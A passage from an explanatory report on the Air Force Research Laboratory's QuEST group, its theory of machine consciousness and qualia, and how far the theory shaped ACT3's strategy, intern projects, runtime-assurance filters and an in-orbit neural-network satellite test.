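The same error almost stops the robot in one case and barely slows it in the other. This makes sense, because an error is more worrying when the predicted uncertainty was low. But a robot that overestimates its uncertainty would rarely pause. With σ at 1.2, about 95% of the command would get through. Grinberg and colleagues recognise that models of this kind can have this problem, and suggest ways to limit it.

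They predict three responses to surprise. Moderate surprise should cause *hesitance*, in which the robot holds back its movements and keeps processing. Large surprise should cause *curiosity* if the robot expects a neutral or good outcome, and *avoidance* if it expects a bad one. A curious robot should open the gate and explore, but in the equation more surprise always closes the gate further. At a surprise of 5, less than 1% of the command would get through. Apart from reflexes, which bypass the gate, the published formula has no term that would let a very surprised robot move. They present the formula as only one possible version, so they could add such a term.

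### What would prove the design wrong

Grinberg and colleagues say that any one of five results would falsify their framework:

- Weakening or removing the second and fifth layers leaves the robot's representations just as good.
- A robot that only watches can identify its own body as well as one that moves and explores.
- The robot reacts to every surprise in the same way, whether it expects something good or bad.
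- Objects lose their identities when the robot imagines them in new situations.
- Imagining new combinations, such as a blue ball bouncing, works no better than training on every combination separately.

Observing curiosity and avoidance would mostly show that the program works as written, because its designers write the rule for both responses into the fifth layer. Removing layers would be a more demanding test, because a simpler system might do just as well.

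The self-recognition test requires a second object that the robot can control, such as a tool or the robot's reflection in a mirror. If the arm were the only thing that moved when the robot sent a command, the second layer would label it "self" almost automatically. A reflection moves whenever the arm does, so the robot could easily misclassify it as part of its body.

The 2026 paper reports no test results, though it promises code for toy versions. It also changes the theory by treating the three properties as conditions that a machine must meet together, whereas the 2021 paper called for a suitable balance between them. The new version is easier to test, because an engineer can remove one property and see what happens. But balance returns in the account of structural coherence, which requires a world model close enough to reality to guide action and abstract enough to generalise. The paper's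 formula for coherence, based on the average surprise over recent moments, shows how well the robot's predictions are doing, but not how abstract its model ought to be.

### Does a useful representation have to be felt?

A robot that passed all five tests would have a representation that helped it learn and act, but passing would not show that it felt anything. The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses colour to explain the problem. An engineer might build a computer that can tell red things from green ones, without either colour seeming to look "a certain way" to the computer.

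Rushby and Sanchez (2018), in *Technology and Consciousness*, a report on eight workshops, describe a related possibility called *inessentialism*. Consciousness may have a function in the human brain, but engineers may achieve the same result by other means, just as they built aircraft that do not flap their wings. This is a serious objection to the claim that machines need consciousness, because it holds even if QuEST is right about why qualia evolved. Researchers also disagree about whether consciousness has a function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* adopts the view that it does as a working hypothesis, while acknowledging that there is no definitive answer.

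The 2026 paper largely avoids the objection by defining a quale as a feature that an agent's goals have made relevant and that its world model can use directly. A photographer may notice reflections in a landscape that other people overlook, so those reflections count as qualia for the photographer. The paper leaves it to future work to determine whether a machine with such features has subjective experience. *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, a 2018 design for a robot's memory, also makes a limited claim, that the robot could have a basic form of consciousness, at least as far as behavioural experiments can test for it.

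QuEST has also looked at medical tests for consciousness. In one, doctors stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. In July 2024 AFRL noted that a positive result on measures of brain activity is strong evidence that a patient is conscious, while a negative one does not rule it out. Researchers can check such tests on people who can report what they experienced, but they have no comparable group of machines known to be conscious.

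Comparing several theories might reduce dependence on any single one. In May 2025, while preparing for its medical workshop, the group asked what five leading neural theories have in common. In December 2024, it had considered replacing the question "conscious or not?" with degrees of similarity to human thought, assessing behaviour separately from internal mechanisms. A language model might then score highly on behaviour and much lower on mechanism.

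S3Q seems to have attracted little outside discussion. A bibliography on the Czech Academy of Sciences' website, for example, lists Schmidt and colleagues' 2021 paper without comment. At its last recorded meeting, in August 2025, the group was still asking whether artificial systems could offer only "mere functional correlates" of consciousness or also reproduce what human experience is like.

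## How far did QuEST shape the work of ACT3?

ACT3 gave QuEST its best chance of influencing Air Force technology. Rogers set up the team, and its senior neuroscientist, Kevin Schmidt, helped write the S3Q theory. QuEST's ideas appear in how ACT3 describes AI and in some of its student projects, but they are much harder to find in the software and control systems the team has built.

### How ACT3 began

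In June 2015 the office of the Air Force chief scientist published the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, about how people should work with autonomous machines. According to AFRL, Greg Zacharias, who became chief scientist that year, wanted a second volume about the machines themselves. He asked Rogers to co-write it and to become the senior scientist overseeing autonomy for the Air Force. The second volume proposed an in-house AI team. The name ACT3 alludes to the third act of a play, which often resolves the conflict.

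The team had its leaders' backing before the volume came out. In 2018 Rogers briefed the secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff, who signed an endorsement of his model. Air University Press published the volume in March 2019. The model has five steps:

1. Build a strong in-house AI team instead of contracting the research out.
2. Start pilot projects of any size, as long as they can produce a success.
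3. Teach staff and leaders what AI is and how the Department of Defense can use it.
4. Follow an AI strategy, chiefly the one in the 2019 volume.
5. Keep up good communication between organisations.

This is a plan for managing research, and it would suit a team with any theory of intelligence. Zacharias and colleagues wanted specialists in everything from basic research to prototypes to work in one team with few layers of management. They adapted some of the team's rules from Skunk Works, Lockheed's aircraft design group. They also wanted to send staff on a short AI course and place them in the team afterward, so that the Air Force would have about ten times as many AI specialists within four years. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* described a more specific purpose, to speed up the development of combat aircraft that AI can fly.

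### QuEST's ideas in the 2019 strategy

Some of the people who worked on the strategy also took part in QuEST. The acknowledgements include Robert Patterson, a psychologist who later spoke to QuEST about his experiments on intuition. Michael Mendenhall, ACT3's chief technology officer, helped write the volume and joined Rogers in QuEST's recorded session about it. AFRL says the session also covered definitions of intelligence, consciousness and qualia.

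Parts of the volume are close to QuEST's thinking. Zacharias and colleagues criticise brittle programs because designers cannot anticipate every situation. They want a machine to work out what sensor data mean for its task, which resembles Rogers' definition of knowledge. They also want machines to be "situated", by which they mean sensing their surroundings, making decisions and acting in a continuous loop, whereas S3Q applies the word to the relationships between qualia. Their list of abbreviations includes "multidomain situated consciousness" but not QuEST.

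They differ from QuEST on representation, the group's main concern. They recommend a design that makes "no commitment on symbolic versus subsymbolic processing", so engineers could use explicit rules, neural networks or both. They blame brittleness partly on designers' habit of choosing a single "best" method, and propose giving a machine several. They are also enthusiastic about deep learning, and credit larger networks, better training methods and more data with great progress in speech recognition.

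The volume also sets out the principles behind ACT3's "flexible AI". Mendenhall told AFRL that Rogers had emphasised the military's need for its own flexible AI to gain an advantage over adversaries. Zacharias and colleagues describe three kinds of flexibility:

- *Task flexibility* lets a machine change its job. A drone that is gathering intelligence might switch to jamming enemy radar.
- *Peer flexibility* lets it move between the roles of subordinate, equal and supervisor. The collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter normally defers to the pilot. If it predicts a crash into the ground and the pilot does not respond to its warnings, it takes over and steers the aircraft to safety. It becomes a subordinate again when the pilot takes back control.
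- *Cognitive flexibility* lets it change how it does a task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a search through possible moves with specialised neural networks.

The F-16 system handles one emergency and AlphaGo plays one game, so a machine can have one kind of flexibility without the others. Neither system needs anything like qualia. In December 2024, Rogers suggested in his outline for the next Kabrisky lecture that insights into qualia might lead to a "new generation of flexible AI". But the 2019 strategy had already defined flexibility by what a machine can do, which leaves engineers free to achieve it in other ways.

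In its announcement of Rogers' presidential award, AFRL says that the volume redirected more than $1 billion of investment in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 towards data analysis, decision aids for commanders and AI for controlling drones. AFRL does not break this figure down. Fiscal year 2018 ended about six months before the volume came out, so only drafts or briefings could have influenced that year's spending.

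James Landreth, a US Navy officer, reviewed the volume by Zacharias and colleagues in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He praised its common vocabulary for the many fields involved but thought it did not show how its proposals would make forces more effective in combat. He expected readers to doubt its prediction that autonomy would reduce staffing, and suggested using concrete measures, such as reconnaissance flight hours per pilot. The comparisons with Amazon and Uber seemed weak to him because those companies built on existing postal services and private cars, while long-range strike has no civilian equivalent. The review is only partly independent, since Air University Press publishes both the journal and the volume. It assesses the strategy rather than ACT3's results, and it does not mention consciousness.

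### Student research on memory

ACT3's summer interns have tried to turn ideas about conscious memory into working software. In August 2024 three of them presented projects on LEABRA (the Local, Error-driven and Associative, Biologically Realistic Algorithm), a method for building and training neural networks that imitates some features of the brain.

Amber Joneleit, an undergraduate at Purdue University, studied catastrophic interference, in which a neural network can abruptly forget what it learned earlier when it learns something new. This happens because the network uses the same weights to store different things it has learned. Suppose a simple network scores an aircraft by adding up the weights of its features. It should give friendly aircraft 1 and hostile aircraft −1. It first learns to recognise a friendly type with swept wings and twin tails by giving each of those features a weight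 of 0.5.

Next, the network trains only on a hostile type with twin tails and a blunt nose. The blunt nose starts with a weight of 0, so this aircraft scores 0.5. Training lowers both weights by 0.75, which brings the score to −1. But the weight for twin tails is now −0.25, so the friendly aircraft scores only 0.25. The network has lost most of what it learned about the friendly aircraft. If the two aircraft shared no features, training on the hostile one would not have changed the friendly one's score.

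According to Joneleit's abstract, which AFRL published, the brain uses two memory systems to avoid this problem. In the medial temporal lobe, which supports conscious memory, only a few cells respond to each event, so similar memories overlap less. The brain later transfers these memories to other areas, including the neocortex, where overlapping patterns help it find what many events have in common. LEABRA includes some of these mechanisms, such as adjustable inhibition, which limits how many of the network's units are active at once.

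Joneleit examined how mechanisms such as sparse activity and inhibition affect forgetting, but the abstract includes no results. The project fits QuEST's programme because it takes engineering ideas from conscious memory. However, an engineer could copy these mechanisms without knowing whether the memories involved are conscious.

Luis El Srouji, a doctoral student at the University of California, Davis, was writing a version of LEABRA that would run faster on graphics processors. He also thought its model of reward learning might help networks pursue goals in a more human way. A third intern, about to start university, argued that LEABRA could not fully reproduce human perception because it lacks phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Neither abstract includes any measurements. The third intern also assumed that feeling affects how people process information, which QuEST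 needs to establish.

### Pain and alignment

Natalie Ryan, the exercise-science student who compared human pain with damage sensing in August 2025, was an intern under Rogers. She wanted uncrewed combat aircraft to be "antifragile rather than unbreakable", and better able to help with missions other than their own. An aircraft with a damaged wing, for example, might avoid hard turns and relay radio messages for others instead of attacking. Pain could be a useful model because it makes people protect an injured part of the body, but engineers could program the same response using ordinary damage sensors. In the abstract AFRL published, Ryan proposes to look for ideas in human anatomy and does not describe a test on an aircraft.

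The strongest claim for QuEST's importance to ACT3 came in a February 2025 talk by Schmidt and Mia Kollia, the team's chief of AI alignment. They argued that a deeper understanding of phenomenal consciousness is key to the models needed to align people and machines, which in Kollia's work means helping them function as a team. They said that the experience of forming a conscious memory is critical to the flexible representations in mammals' brains, and asked whether artificial networks need something similar. AFRL's abstract for the talk describes ACT3 as "on the QuEST for artificial consciousness".

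A machine that represented a situation as its human teammate does might better predict what the teammate would notice or misunderstand. But it would not necessarily share the teammate's aims, just as a con artist can understand a victim's mind very well without sharing the victim's aims. Schmidt and Kollia's abstract presents a thesis for discussion and reports no experiment.

In August 2024, Madie Justice, an intern, applied research on consciousness to military ethics. Many leaders want to keep a person "in the loop" when AI helps make important decisions. Justice objected that people may not become conscious of a decision until up to ten seconds after making it. She concluded that a consciously ethical person in the loop is impossible, and recommended paying more attention to training data and to educating users. Even if the ten-second figure is right for some choices, it does not rule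 out conscious oversight of a decision that takes several minutes, because the person has time to reconsider.

### The Cognitive Engine and its endorsements

AFRL's *About the Autonomy Capability Team (ACT3)* defines AI as a machine's ability to gather observations, create knowledge and apply that knowledge to tasks. This is very close to QuEST's definition of intelligence. The page also predicts that machines will generate most of our knowledge, a prediction Rogers made in 2018.

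The main product it describes, however, is the Air and Space Force Cognitive Engine, a set of software tools for developing AI. The tools help users find and package data, train programs on graphics processors, and test and deploy the results. They run on a laptop or on a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a common system for distributing work among computers. AFRL's examples of what staff could build with them include programs that inspect aircraft for damage or predict when a part will need maintenance.

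The Cognitive Engine could support research on qualia-like representations, but it would work just as well for ordinary deep learning. It has more in common with the "Knowledge Platform" in the 2019 strategy, which was also meant to combine shared computing with a new way of organising the work.

The page also quotes several computer scientists praising ACT3. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, commends it for combining different kinds of program. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University mentions its attention to continuous learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Rauf Izmailov emphasise context, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft mentions unspecified "significant breakthroughs". They mostly praise combining many methods, which fits the strategy's cognitive flexibility, and none mentions qualia.

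These endorsements are weak evidence of ACT3's quality, because the team chose them and they are undated. One is from Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT. Minsky died in January 2016, two years before the Air Force's leaders endorsed the ACT3 model, so he could not have assessed what the team later built. He may have been commenting on an early proposal or on related work.

Several of the endorsers also had ties to the Air Force, so they were not simply outside observers. In *AFRL/AFOSR & ACT3 Autonomy in Research FY24*, Riecken (2024) presented a research programme of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which is part of AFRL. The slides list LeCun, Vapnik, Minsky, Winston and Mitchell among the programme's scientists, along with "Cap-Rogers". Riecken does not say what support each of them received.

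### Autopilots and safety filters

In 2024 ACT3 interns were using diffusion models to develop a flexible autopilot. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture or other output by removing the noise step by step. Jay Bhan, a student at MIT, used a simulated racing car in place of an aircraft. A user would describe a desired situation in words, such as the car being further to the left, and the model would edit a picture of the current scene to match. A separate planning program could then work out how to reach that situation.

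This is a little like the "simulated" part of S3Q, because the system creates an image of a situation that has not happened yet. But the interns did not need the theory to adapt existing image-generation methods. A second MIT student, Sam Vinu-Srivatsan, tested related software in a very different simulated environment and said it worked there too. AFRL's abstract gives no success rate.

ACT3's safe-autonomy researchers work on runtime assurance, a filter that checks a controller's commands and changes the unsafe ones. In one common method, the filter makes the smallest change that will keep the system safe. The Air Force Materiel Command (AFMC), which includes AFRL, reported in June 2023 that Kerianne Hobbs of AFRL had led work on a 38-page article on runtime assurance in a control engineering magazine.

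Suppose a satellite must keep its camera at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Call the remaining margin h, so that a camera 55 degrees from the Sun has an h of 10. The filter might require

dh/dt ≥ −0.1h

with time in seconds. The camera may then turn towards the Sun at no more than 1 degree per second. If a neural network asks for 3 degrees per second, the filter reduces the command to 1. With only 1 degree of margin left, the limit falls to 0.1 degrees per second, so the camera slows down before it can cross the boundary.

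In August 2024 David van Wijk, an intern from Texas A&M University, showed QuEST a filter that could guarantee a system's safety despite unknown disturbances, as long as they stayed within a known limit. He demonstrated it in simulations, including one of a rotating spacecraft. His work extended standard control theory and did not deal with how a machine represents the world to itself.

### A neural network in orbit

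The best measurements of ACT3's engineering come from the satellite experiment that AFRL announced in July 2026. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. Most of them work at The Aerospace Corporation, a separate organisation, but Hobbs previously directed the AFRL programme that led to the experiment.

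The satellite had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team trained a neural network in a simulation based on textbook physics, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The team then ran thousands more simulations, ten tests with the satellite's type of processor, and eight that added other flight hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in calculating the network's commands, which the team could fix before the flight.

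In orbit, the network kept the sensor far enough from the Sun, but about 1,250 seconds into the test, doing so meant turning it away from its target by more than the acceptable limit of 30 degrees. A "watchdog", a statistical model that uses activity inside the network to estimate how well it will perform, had begun to predict the problem at about 900 seconds. Rogers counts the sense of confidence among people's "qualia about qualia", but the engineers obtained a practical estimate of confidence without a theory of qualia.

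AFRL says the watchdog and safety filters ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded without letting them control the satellite. Hobbs and colleagues left a full analysis of the filters for later work. AFRL called the flight a "pivotal shift" towards AI that directly controls a spacecraft's orientation. But the University of Würzburg had already done this with another neural network, which sent commands to its satellite's reaction wheels and magnetic actuators.

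QuEST's theory had little influence on the experiment. Its designers described the task using physical directions and angles, the kind of objective representation that the group criticises. To deal with the gap between simulation and reality, they tested in increasingly realistic conditions. None of the paper's 54 references is about consciousness.

QuEST's meetings gave some of the researchers a place to present earlier work. In August 2024 Arturo de la Barcena, then an ACT3 intern, told the group about a project to train a satellite controller in a simple simulation and move it to a more realistic one. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The meetings may have helped ACT3 train staff and exchange ideas, even where the team did not use QuEST's theory.

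ACT3 was still active in 2026. Rogers told AFRL that the flight was a "perfect example" of the team's mission to put AI into use at scale, and AFRL plans more complex tests. For now, Hobbs and colleagues expect engineers to train a network on the ground and keep it fixed while it controls a spacecraft. A network that kept learning in orbit would be closer to what QuEST wants, but engineers could test much less of its behaviour before launch.
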